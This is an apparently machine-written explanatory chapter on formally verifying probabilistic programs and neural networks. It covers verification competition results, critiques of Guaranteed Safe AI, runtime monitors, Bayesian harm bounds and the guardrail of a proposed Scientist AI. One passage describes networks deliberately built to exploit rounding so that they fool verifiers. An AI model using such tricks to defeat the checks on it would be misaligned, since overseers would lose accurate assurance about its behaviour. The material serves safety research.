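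| Type of error | Edward | Pyro | Stan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference algorithm or accuracy | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Shape or range of data and parameters | 13 | 41 | 0 | 54 |
| Numerical | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Language or translation | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 16 | 45 | 6 | 67 |

Developers accepted 51 of the 67 reports and rejected 8. The total depends partly on the counting method, because the researchers counted each place in the code that needed a fix, and 30 of the accepted fixes were in a single contribution to PyTorch, the library underneath Pyro. The figures describe versions from 2018, but they show that a short, readable model can depend on tens of thousands of lines of code that its author never reads.

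One of the errors appeared in a test program where every y was exactly seven times the corresponding x, so the inferred slope should have been about 7. Edward, Pyro and the older system BUGS all gave that answer, but Stan's average was close to 1. The program gave another variable a beta distribution, which is zero outside the range from 0 to 1. Because the program hadn't declared those limits separately, Stan's sampler tried values outside them, and the resulting undefined probabilities disrupted its search. Once the program declared the limits, Stan returned 7. Stan had printed warnings, but it often reaches the right answer despite such warnings. A reader of the original program would have seen the correct constraint and had no reason to expect the wrong slope.

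Proofs about the software can rule out some errors that testing might miss. Becker and colleagues give such a proof for GenJAX's vectorization step, which converts code for one item into code that processes many items in parallel. They define a small mathematical language that captures GenJAX's core and prove that a vectorized program in it behaves like the corresponding number of independent runs of the original.

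They also prove that engineers get the same result whether they vectorize a model and then derive its inference operations, or derive the operations for one item and then vectorize those. In the second case, the engineers have to multiply the items' probabilities. If the mug program runs on three tables, it might produce a mug with a blob, an empty table without a blob, and a blob without a mug. These runs have probabilities of 0.18, 0.72 and 0.08, so their joint probability is about 0.0104. GenJAX relies on this equivalence whenever it vectorizes a model.

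The theorem covers the small language, but users run a larger implementation in Python. The theorem treats random draws as independent, while a computer generates them from numerical seeds. If the compiler fixed the seeds before vectorizing the code, every item would receive the same random number, and a thousand particles would all contain the same guess. GenJAX avoids this by vectorizing first, but the correctness of that step depends on the compiler's code. The theorem also requires a program's branches to record the same variables, whereas the implementation accepts branches that record different ones and fills the gaps with a "not a number" value.

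The proof therefore covers some array-handling errors, which are related to the largest group of errors that ProbFuzz found. It doesn't cover a wrong formula in a probability distribution, a rounding error or a Markov chain stopped too soon. Random test programs, exact solutions and guaranteed bounds on small models remain useful for finding those errors.

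## What can be proved about trained neural networks

The proof for the two-sensor program listed all eight of its runs. A trained network usually has far too many possible inputs to list, and its weights have no labels that would help to group those inputs. But the network is a fixed formula built from additions, multiplications and a few simple nonlinear functions, so a computer can calculate limits on its output for a whole region of inputs at once.

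### Covering every input in a region

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general problem. A network computes a function f, and the user chooses a set of inputs X and a property ψ of the output. The verifier must decide whether ψ(f(x)) holds for every x in X. In practice, it looks for a counterexample, an input in X whose output violates ψ. Showing that none exists proves the property.

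The most widely studied property is local robustness. The user takes one correctly labeled image, allows every pixel value to move up or down by at most a small amount ε, and requires the network's label to stay the same. A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so even if each can move only one step up or down, there are about 10¹⁴⁶⁶ variants.

Interval bound propagation applies the range tracking described earlier to one layer after another. For example, a network might have two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes y₁ = x₁ + x₂ and y₂ = x₁ − x₂, and the next layer adds them to get z. The method correctly computes the interval [−2, 2] for both y₁ and y₂, then adds the two intervals to get [−4, 4] for z. But z equals 2x₁, so it lies in [−2, 2]. It could reach 4 only if y₁ and y₂ were both 2, which would require x₂ to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The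 method is fast, but such overestimates compound in deep networks.

Linear bound propagation, the basis of a family of algorithms called CROWN, avoids this error by expressing each bound as a formula in the original inputs. Here the x₂ terms cancel, and the bound for z is exactly [−2, 2].

Nonlinear units make the bounds approximate again. The most common is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the network applies a ReLU to y₁ and y₂ before adding them, and the user wants to prove that the sum never exceeds 2.5. The true maximum is 2, so the property holds, but intervals give an upper limit of 4. For a number y between −2 and 2, the ReLU's output never exceeds the straight line y/2 + 1, so the sum is at most (y₁/2 + 1) + (y₂/2 + 1) = x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. This limit is tighter than 4 but still too high to prove the property.

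A verifier can then use branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases:

- If y₁ is negative, its ReLU outputs zero, and the other outputs at most 2.
- If y₁ is zero or more and y₂ is negative, the sum is just y₁, which is at most 2.
- If neither is negative, the sum is y₁ + y₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2.

The three cases cover every input, so the property holds. With enough time, this procedure settles any property of this kind for a ReLU network, at least in exact arithmetic. But each unit that could be either positive or negative may double the number of cases.

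In the 2017 paper that introduced the Reluplex solver, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. Like a Bayes net, a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle. The condition "a or not b" fails only when a is 0 and b is 1, and a ReLU applied to b − a outputs 1 in that case and 0 for every other combination of 0s and 1s. With one such unit per condition, the network can count the broken conditions, and further units can flag inputs that are neither 0 nor 1. Proving that the count is never zero when all inputs are 0 or 1 is then the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution, so no known verifier is fast on every network.

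### The 2026 competition

Many practical cases are much easier than the worst case. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 verifiers from 11 teams, compared with eight teams listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 problems, each consisting of a network, a property and a time limit.

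The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 problems, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108. Its developers had a language model write the code. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, solved 1,551, or 46 percent. It searches for counterexamples and then tries linear bounds without branching.

Almost a third of the problems in these totals concern two very small networks, which are sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters each. α,β-CROWN solved all of those problems and 91 percent of the rest. The table shows its results on seven of the benchmarks.

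| Networks | Parameters | What has to hold | Problems | Proved | Disproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | Every point in a box around a sentence and its variants gets the same class | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Turn advice meets set conditions over ranges of aircraft states | 186 | 139 | 47 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 200 | 123 | 0 |
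| Power grid control | 4,000–680,000 | Predicted settings come close enough to meeting physical limits | 69 | 62 | 6 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 45 | 0 | 36 |
| Photo classifiers with 100 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Label survives small changes to every pixel | 200 | 127 | 33 |
| VGG-16 photo classifier | 138 million | Label survives changes to selected pixels or to all of them | 18 | 18 | 0 |

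A verifier can solve a problem by finding a counterexample, so a solved problem doesn't necessarily mean a safe network. The sentence classifiers failed 61 percent of their specifications, although their designers had trained them to be robust. For the traffic-sign networks, α,β-CROWN found many counterexamples and no proofs.

The collision avoidance networks show how much the tools have improved. Each has 300 units and five inputs that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft. When researchers first verified the ten properties, individual checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds per problem.

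Designers can also train networks to be easier to verify, but these networks tend to be less accurate. One set of image classifiers in the competition was trained this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A network trained to withstand changes of 2/255 in each pixel value (two steps on the usual brightness scale) labeled 84 percent of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove robustness for 66 percent. The same architecture trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labeled 57 percent correctly and was provably robust on 35 percent. On a wider network, 14 percent of the checks were still undecided after 1,000 seconds.

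### Size is not the only limit

α,β-CROWN solved all of the verification problems for VGG-16 but only 62 percent of those for the vision transformers, even though VGG-16 has nearly two thousand times as many parameters. The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Difficulty also depends on the region of inputs. Some of the VGG-16 properties let only a single pixel change, and others let all 150,528 input values change. Fifteen of the 18 proofs took under half a minute each, and the other three took about 18 minutes each.

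The transformers are also harder to verify because attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input and passes the results through an exponential function, so straight lines approximate it less closely than they do a ReLU. The benchmark already uses networks simplified for verification, with only two or three layers of three attention heads each and one standard component replaced by a simpler one. These networks label about 60 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The benchmark limits pixel changes to 1/255 and time to 100 seconds per problem.

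Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems, most in about a second. The benchmark can't confirm this result, which would be a striking advance, because its designers had removed the images for which a standard search found counterexamples. If a tool always answered "proved", its errors might therefore go undetected. ACT also received ten penalties on other benchmarks for wrong answers or missing counterexamples.

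GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, more than two million times as many as these transformers. The inputs are another obstacle, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ prompts of 100 tokens, and prompts with similar meanings may have few tokens in common. Even a verifier fast enough for a frontier model would need a formal specification to check, and nobody has one for most of the properties people care about, such as never helping a user plan a crime.

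### Spreading the work over several GPUs

Memory is another limit, because standard tools keep the network's weights and the coefficients of the linear bounds on a single graphics processor (GPU). Vorobyov and Ilyushin adapted two methods for training large models on many GPUs and tested the adapted methods on two GPUs.

Tensor parallelism divides both the weights and the coefficients between the GPUs. For a network with one very wide hidden layer, it cut peak memory per GPU from 26.8 to 13.5 gigabytes. But the implementation used intervals for some of the bounds inside deeper networks to avoid constant communication between the GPUs. Its bounds matched those from a single GPU almost exactly for a small two-layer network, but were off by up to 5.6 for four layers and up to 792 for six. They were still sound, but bounds that loose can rarely prove anything useful.

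The other method, fully sharded data parallelism, stores part of each weight matrix on each GPU and assembles a full matrix only while the calculation needs it. The bounds were identical to the last bit, and peak memory fell by 34 to 39 percent for wide networks.

This saving disappeared in branch and bound. To tighten its bounds, α,β-CROWN adjusts the slope of a line for each ReLU, separately for each case. In one test, the weights took up 1.5 megabytes and the slopes about 1.5 gigabytes, so dividing the weights between two GPUs didn't help. Peak memory rose slightly, from 1,537 to 1,541 megabytes per GPU. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to divide the slopes. Even if that works, it won't reduce the number of cases α,β-CROWN has to examine.

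### Networks built to be verified

Two-level lattice networks offer a cleaner test of the checkability premise, because they are trained networks whose architecture makes verification easier. Ferlez, Khedr and Shoukry (2021), in *Fast BATLLNN*, describe a verifier designed for them. Such a network computes N linear functions of its input, arranges them in M groups that may overlap, takes the smallest value in each group, and outputs the largest of these:

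f(x) = max over groups j of ( min over functions i in group j of ℓᵢ(x) ).

For example, a robot arm might set its speed in meters per second from x, the distance in meters to the nearest person:

speed = max( min(x/2, 1), min(x − 2, 1.5) ).

The engineers want to prove that the speed never exceeds 1.2 when someone is within 2.5 meters. For the output to exceed 1.2, every function in at least one group would have to exceed 1.2. The constant 1 rules this out for the first group. The second group contains x − 2, which exceeds 1.2 only beyond 3.2 meters, so that group can't meet the condition within 2.5 meters either. These two small checks, one per group, prove the property.

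Lower limits take more work. The output falls below a limit only if every group contains at least one function below it, and a different function may be responsible in each group. The verifier divides the input space along the lines where each function equals the limit. Within each resulting region, every function stays on one side of the limit, so a single check settles the region. N functions of n inputs create at most

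C(N,0) + C(N,1) + … + C(N,n)

regions, where C(N,k) is the number of ways to choose k things from N. With 64 functions and two inputs, that is at most 2,081 regions, even though 64 functions could in principle be above or below the limit in 2⁶⁴ combinations.

The time needed to verify a lattice network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons if the number of inputs is fixed. Ferlez and colleagues report that their algorithm, which checks only whether each output stays within its own range, halves the most important exponent in the running time compared with an earlier algorithm. Their tool was 400 to 1,900 times as fast as leading general verifiers of the time on the same lattice networks and properties.

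The theorem helps only when a network has few inputs, far fewer than the thousands of pixel values in an image. With ten inputs instead of two, 64 functions can create about 184 billion regions. If the number of inputs can grow without bound, lattice networks can encode logic puzzles too. Each condition becomes a group, and each "a" or "not a" in it becomes a linear function, so finding an output below the limit means satisfying every condition.

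General tools have also improved. According to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (2023), the specialized verifier could compete only on the lattice-network benchmark. It did not enter in 2026, when α,β-CROWN solved all 32 problems in that benchmark and took less than eight seconds on the largest networks. All of these networks have two inputs and one output, so the result doesn't show how the two approaches would compare on harder cases.

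Lattice networks are good evidence that built-in structure can make verification fundamentally easier. A verifier can read the linear functions that make up a lattice network's behavior directly from its weights, whereas in an ordinary ReLU network it may have to work through many combinations of active and inactive units to find them. A lattice network can represent any function that an ordinary ReLU network can, but it may need many more parameters, and Ferlez and colleagues did not study how many.

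But this structure, unlike the mug program's, includes no assumptions about objects or sensors, and nobody has to know what any of the linear functions means. The evidence supports designing systems in a mathematically convenient form, which doesn't require writing a readable model of the world.

### From real numbers to real hardware

Most verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but deployed networks round their calculations. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity built networks that exploit this difference to fool verifiers. For example, one unit might compute 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³, which equals 1 in exact arithmetic but can come out as 0 on the deployed system. If a later layer uses the result as a switch, the network can behave as proved when the result is 1 and differently when it is 0. The verifier's bound is correct for the exact sum but does not cover the deployed system's result.

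The verifier therefore has to allow for every order of operations and level of precision that the deployed system might use, or the engineers have to fix these in advance. PyRAT, which came third in the 2026 competition, accounts for rounding when it runs on an ordinary processor, but this doesn't automatically cover a network that later runs on different hardware.

Rounding matters even when nobody is trying to cheat. In earlier years, the competition accepted counterexamples that missed the specification by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove the exact property while another "disproved" the looser one, and both counted as correct. Under the 2026 rules, a counterexample's input must meet the specification exactly, and the organizers run the network in one fixed software environment. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still gets its points,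 but the result can't overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference calculation is also rounded, so borderline cases may still come out differently elsewhere.

The competition also checks counterexamples and proofs differently. Anyone can run a network on a proposed counterexample, but when a tool reports a proof, the organizers receive only its verdict. They can catch a false proof if another tool finds a valid counterexample or if they know the answer in advance. SobolBox, for example, got full marks on the lattice networks although it bases its "proofs" on sampling, and its developer calls such answers unsound. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that others can check, but describe this as a longer-term goal.

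### Controllers and filters

Pixel limits are popular partly because they are easy to write down. Controllers allow more meaningful specifications, because their inputs and outputs are physical quantities. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes 12 benchmarks in which a network controls a simulated system and the verifier has to follow both the network and the system over time. In one, a network with five layers of 20 units controls a car's acceleration. The car ahead starts at least 79 meters away and suddenly brakes. The verifier has to prove that, for the next five seconds, the gap stays above 10 meters plus the distance the following car travels in 1.4 seconds.

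The network makes 50 decisions in that time, and each affects the situation for the next. Small errors in the bounds can therefore accumulate even though the network is tiny. The proof also relies on equations for how cars move, so it is partly about a model of the world.

Verification may benefit language models indirectly, since verified networks have been suggested as filters in front of larger systems. One of the sentence classifiers recognizes when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognizes medical questions. Building a specification starts with changing characters and words in a sentence and having a language model produce further variants. Each version is then turned into a list of 30 numbers, which defines a point, and the specification uses the smallest box that contains all of these points.

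A proof covers every point in the box, including points that no sentence produces, but a new paraphrase may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that turns sentences into numbers, which is a serious gap because that model determines which sentences fall in the box.

### What replaces proof in frontier models

For larger networks, some verifiers offer statistical guarantees instead. NNV and its successor n2v can run a network on samples and use conformal prediction to bound its behavior with a stated probability. This scales better than exact methods, but the guarantee allows for exceptions and depends on how the user draws the samples.

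Developers and outside testers mostly evaluate frontier models by measuring their behavior, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. Such tests can show that one model misbehaves more often than another, but they can't rule out any behavior in situations that nobody tested.

A measured failure rate is also harder to update than a calculated one. How often the mug robot closes its gripper on nothing follows from stated assumptions about the sensor, so an engineer can recalculate that rate if the sensor gets worse. A language model's failure rate is measured, so testers have to run new tests if people start giving the model a different kind of task.

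## When a proof about a model holds in the world

The proof about the two-sensor alarm gave a false-alarm probability of 0.0004, within the limit of 0.001, on the assumption that the sensors err independently. Suppose they share a power supply, and a glitch in the supply fires both of them with probability 0.005. The probability of a false alarm is then

0.005 + 0.995 × 0.0004 ≈ 0.0054,

more than five times the limit. The proof contains no error, but the program it describes is misspecified, because it leaves out the power supply.

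Careful testing can miss a misspecified model. An engineer who tests each sensor separately will find that it fires by mistake about 2.5 percent of the time. The original proof holds for any rate up to 3.16 percent, so the test seems to confirm it. Only a test that records both sensors together can reveal the problem. The glitch also lowers the probability that an alarm indicates a real fault from 0.96 to about 0.63.

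Dalrymple and colleagues mention a similar calculation for a car that detects objects with lidar, cameras and radar. The calculation assumes that the sensors fail independently, which would be false in fog thick enough to blind both the lidar and the cameras.

### How data can strengthen a wrong conclusion

More data may not correct a false assumption that sensors are independent. Suppose the engineer lets the program estimate q, the rate at which a sensor fires by mistake, from checks on a healthy machine. The program starts with every value of q equally likely and, assuming independence, calculates the false-alarm probability as q². If the data match the true frequencies, the program assigns a probability of about 60 percent to the alarm meeting its limit after 100 checks, about 95 percent after 1,000, and nearly 100 percent after 10,000. The true false-alarm probability is always 0.0054.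 After 10,000 checks, both sensors have fired together about 54 times, while the program predicts about 6. This mismatch doesn't change the program's estimate of q because, under the independence assumption, the estimate depends only on the total number of firings.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) describe the general pattern in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* Suppose the observations are independent and a Bayesian system has a list of theories that assign probabilities to them. If the true theory is on the list with a prior above zero, the posterior converges to it. If the true theory is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories with the smallest relative entropy to the truth. Relative entropy measures how badly one distribution predicts data drawn from another. In the sensor example, the closest theory has independent sensors and q of about 0.025, which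 gets each sensor's rate right but the false-alarm rate wrong.

### Properties of scenes instead of pixels

Models of how data arise can still supply something that verifiers of image networks badly need, which is a way to state the property. Suppose a car has to brake for pedestrians. Nobody can list all the arrangements of pixels that show a pedestrian, so nobody can write this requirement as a condition on images. But suppose engineers have a generator g that turns a scene s and incidental details z, such as the lighting, into an image. If f is the car's controller, they can require that

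f(g(s, z)) = brake

for every scene s with a pedestrian less than 10 meters ahead and every z in a stated range. "Pedestrian" now refers to an object that the designers put into the scene. This is probably the best argument for structure in verification, because without a specification there is nothing to prove.

*Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this approach to a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the center line, p, and its heading error, θ. A fixed rule then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, which turns the aircraft back toward the line. A second network, trained on 10,000 images from a flight simulator, generates such images from p, θ and two unnamed numbers meant to capture other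 differences, such as how much of a center-line dash is in view.

Joining the generator to the controller produces a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixel values. The researchers divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause, and the researchers used equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft might reach next. This proved that an aircraft starting anywhere on the runway stays on it if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10 degrees of straight ahead, it reaches a region near the center line within 16 seconds and stays there.

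These results concern an aircraft on a runway, which is much closer to what people care about than a proof that a label stays the same when pixels change slightly. But they hold only for images that the generator can produce. To see how much the generator might miss, Katz and colleagues measured the distance from each training image to the nearest generated one. They also tried a generator that had learned to produce only views between the center-line dashes, and the distances were clearly larger. A proof that used this generator could have been valid without covering views that include a dash.

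Even for the better generator, the measurement compares generated images with the simulator's images, not with a real runway. The training images came from a 200-meter stretch of one runway, and the researchers left other weather and times of day to future work. To make the problem small enough for a verifier, they also shrank color images of 200 by 360 pixels to grayscale images of 8 by 16 and replaced the first generator with a simpler network that imitates it, according to *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024).

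This system has little hand-built structure. People chose position and heading as inputs and wrote the equations of motion, while training produced the generator and the controller. The benefit came from giving the verifier physically meaningful variables, which did not require a readable account of how runway images arise.

### The case against proofs about the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) argues that proofs will not give strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats in the near term. One of his examples is the lander that took the Perseverance rover to Mars. Engineers formally checked its software for bugs, but they had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a defective transistor wouldn't stop the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20 percent of the failure risk in Mars missions to software, so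 even flawless code would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

He thinks it would be much harder to prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, because that would require simulating a virus in a human body over years. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes of the life of one very simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The simulation would also need measurements of the body's initial state, and mapping a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, another critic, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, compared such proposals to asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

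Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI framework, answered both critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She argues that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will be below 50 degrees is accurate whether the temperature is 20 or 49. She wants models that are sound overapproximations, which allow everything that can happen and possibly more. For viruses, she suggests checking every viral protein against every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell, the virus can't infect people. The check would also reject some useful gene therapies.

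This would take far less work than simulating a body, but it covers only one route to harm. Dickson mentions another: someone could use the gene-editing tool CRISPR to insert dangerous DNA into human cells, which need not depend on a virus's proteins. An overapproximation is sound only if it includes every relevant route, and the people who build it can overlook one, just as whoever wrote the alarm program overlooked the power supply. Dickson expects AI to help with theorem proving, but a better prover would not find this kind of error, because it is in the model.

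Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the framework, makes a narrower proposal. A biosafety board would approve a list of DNA sequences, and the proof would show only that a synthesis machine can't make anything else. This makes the proof much more realistic, because it doesn't have to establish which sequences are safe. Dickson would still ask how anyone knows that the machine in the laboratory matches the one in the proof. Ammann's answer is to combine proofs with cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware.

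In the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro also points to bridges. Engineers know when their formulas are valid, and people rely on the bridges for decades. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 percent per decade. This history shows that models of physical systems can become good enough to trust, but also that early models can be badly wrong and that even a mature discipline still has some failures.

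The framework doesn't require the probability of harm to be zero. Dickson thinks its advocates mostly expect that, but Agustín Martínez Suñé replied that the safety specification can allow some probability of harm. Still, misspecification can invalidate a proved limit of 0.1 percent as easily as a limit of zero.

Another commenter on Dickson's essay raised the problem of side effects. Programmers can prove that a program meets its specification, but it is much harder to prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server. That proof would need a model of every system the program might reach.

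Ammann accepts such limits. She recommends the approach for electrical grids, supply chains and other well-understood domains, and considers it unpromising for chatbots. Hatfield-Dodds objected in the comments that advocates cite well-understood, closed domains to argue that the approach is feasible, but the dangers of advanced AI to argue that it is necessary. In the post, Ammann connects the two by arguing that secure software and infrastructure would leave a hostile AI with fewer ways to do damage. This is a good reason to verify infrastructure, but it falls short of a guarantee about what an advanced AI system will do.

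### Proving a property for a set of models

Engineers who doubt an assumption can prove a property for a set of models, as with the mug robot's range of error rates. For the alarm, they might allow glitches with any probability up to g. The false-alarm probability is then at most g + (1 − g) × 0.0004. This bound stays within the limit only if g is no more than 0.0006, so they need evidence that glitches are that rare.

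The engineers could also drop every assumption about how the sensors' errors are related. In the worst case, the two sensors always err together, and the probability of a false alarm is 0.02, or 20 times the limit. To meet the limit even then, the engineers would have to buy sensors that are 20 times as reliable, each firing by mistake at most once in a thousand cases. The proof would then cover glitches, lightning and any other shared cause, as long as each sensor's own rate stayed that low.

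Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that the world model include a set of possible behaviors for each person, because an accurate and readable model of human behavior may be impossible. The verifier would have to check every behavior in the set. Suppose a person may move in any direction at up to 2 meters per second, and a robot arm needs half a second to stop. The arm has to begin stopping whenever anyone comes within a meter. The proof doesn't depend on predicting what people will do, but in a busy kitchen the arm would stop so often that it would get little done.

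Dalrymple and colleagues also give a simple way to allow for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With an error probability of 0.001 per step, the guaranteed probability of safety over 1,000 steps is only about 37 percent. Someone has to estimate ε separately, because the proof provides no way to do so.

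### Monitoring the assumptions

Guarantees over short periods are easier to obtain, and Ammann describes how a system could use them. An advanced controller runs the system, and a simpler, more cautious controller serves as a backup. Before each step, the system checks whether the backup could still bring it to safety afterward. For the taxiing aircraft, this might mean checking whether the brakes could still stop it before the edge of the runway. If not, the backup takes over immediately, so nobody has to verify the advanced controller over a long period.

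Ammann would add a run-time monitor, which compares observations with the model's predictions and switches to the backup if they diverge. For the alarm, the monitor could count how often both sensors fire during 1,000 checks of machines that engineers know to be healthy. The original program predicts an average of 0.4 such cases, but the glitches raise it to 5.4. If the monitor reports a problem at four or more cases, it will reject a correct program less than once in a thousand runs and detect the glitches about 79 percent of the time.

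By then, several false alarms have already occurred. That may be acceptable for an alarm, but not for a system in which each failure kills someone. The monitor also needs a safe fallback, and it can detect a broken assumption only through quantities that someone chose to record. If it recorded each sensor's rate separately, it would miss the glitches.

The framework's guarantees depend on a model, and a monitor tests whether that model still applies. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee", which is true of an unconditional guarantee. *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (Zou, 2026) gives the example of an autonomous vehicle validated for particular conditions. If visibility falls or the sensors become less reliable, the vehicle has to detect the change and work out what it means for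 safe operation.

### Cautious bounds over many theories

Instead of waiting for one model to fail, a system can consider several from the start. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues compare this to a committee whose members hold different theories, one of which is correct. Averaging their estimates of risk could drown out the correct member. Using the highest estimate would be safe, but one implausible theory could then block every action. The paper's compromise is to find the theory τ that maximizes

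P(τ | D) × P(harm | x, τ, D),

where D is the data and x is the situation and the proposed action. The system then uses that theory's own estimate of harm as its bound.

Suppose that, given the data, there is a 0.9 probability that the alarm's sensors are independent and a 0.1 probability that they share glitches. The average false-alarm probability is 0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.0054 = 0.0009, which meets the limit. But the cautious rule selects the glitch theory, because its product (0.00054) is larger than the independence theory's (0.00036). The rule therefore uses 0.0054 as the bound and rejects the design.

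The paper proves that, with enough independent data, this bound is at least as high as the true risk. It doesn't establish in general how much data is enough. If the glitch theory had a probability of only 0.05, the products would be 0.00038 and 0.00027, and the rule would accept the design. For data that are not independent, the paper offers bounds that hold only with some probability, and tighter bounds are less likely to hold. All of these guarantees require the true theory to have a prior probability above zero, so they don't help if nobody thought of the glitches.

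*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) applies Bayesian caution to a larger proposal called Scientist AI, which would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. It would consider many explanations of the data and favor simple ones that fit, to avoid overconfidence in any one of them.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops a safety argument for the main component of an AI system, a Predictor that estimates the probability that a statement is true. Its training data distinguish facts, such as measurements, from records that someone made a claim. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate whether releasing it would cause harm.

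The paper proves that training produces a dangerous Predictor with probability at most C × R. R is the largest share of Predictors that are dangerous at any level of training loss before training begins, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply such a share. To use invented numbers, if R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors and training never rewards them.

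This bound applies to the harm that an exact Bayesian posterior would predict, which may differ from harm in the real world. The argument requires at least one candidate model to be correct. To make this plausible, the researchers allow models in natural language, mathematics or code of any length, so the candidates are unlikely to omit power glitches altogether. But if the data contain too little about glitches, an honest Predictor could report a low risk, and the guardrail would then approve the alarm. The researchers say their theorem does not cover honest mistakes of this kind.

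Nobody can compute an exact posterior over so many models, so the plan is to train a neural network to approximate it. The system can also return readable intermediate statements that support an answer. But Scientist AI reduces the risk of a missing hypothesis by giving up the small, fully readable model that made the alarm easy to verify.

### Do learned systems have the same gap?

Proofs about trained networks also depend on assumptions about the world. They cover sets of inputs people have chosen, and Ladner and colleagues note that many verifiers assume exact arithmetic. Statistical tests assume that future cases will resemble the test cases. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

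However, some strategies need fewer such beliefs. Someone who tests the complete alarm on thousands of healthy machines will measure a false-alarm rate of about 0.54 percent without knowing anything about power supplies. A neural network trained on pairs of readings from those machines, with no built-in assumption that the sensors are independent, could also learn that they often fire together, and would then be more accurate than the program. If the manufacturer later installed a worse power supply, both the network and the program would be wrong until someone updated them.

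People may also fail to notice the mistake in the program. A reader can see that both sensors depend only on the fault, and may ask what else could affect them. But the program assumes there are no glitches simply by omitting a variable for them, so the reader has to know enough about the machine to think of glitches. The experiments with temporal logic and apartment prices suggest that people often overlook problems even when they can see the whole specification or model.

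Explicit structure helps more once a test has revealed a problem. If the sensors fire together much more often than their separate rates predict, they probably have a common cause. The engineer can add one:

```
@gen
def monitor():
    fault = bernoulli(0.01) @ "fault"
    glitch = bernoulli(0.005) @ "glitch"
    chance = 0.95 if fault else 0.02
    if glitch:
        chance = 1.0
    first = bernoulli(chance) @ "first"
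    second = bernoulli(chance) @ "second"
    return first and second
```

The new program gives the correct false-alarm probability of 0.0054. The engineer can also use it to evaluate a repair before building it. If each sensor had its own power supply, with independent glitches at the same rate, each would fire by mistake with probability 0.0249. Both would do so with probability 0.0249², or about 0.0006, so the alarm would meet its limit again.

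## Inverse graphics as a test case in vision

Inverse graphics applies the same method as the alarm program to a larger problem. The alarm program has to explain two yes-or-no readings, while a robot has to work out which objects are in front of it, and where they are, from the tens of thousands of distance measurements its depth camera produces at once.

In *3DP3* (2021), Gothoskar, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues describe a system of this kind, written in the language Gen. Its main task is to estimate each object's 6D pose (three numbers for position and three for orientation). Researchers have measured learned systems on this task for years, so it tests both whether a structured system can compete with them and whether people can read and verify it.

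### How 3DP3 describes a scene

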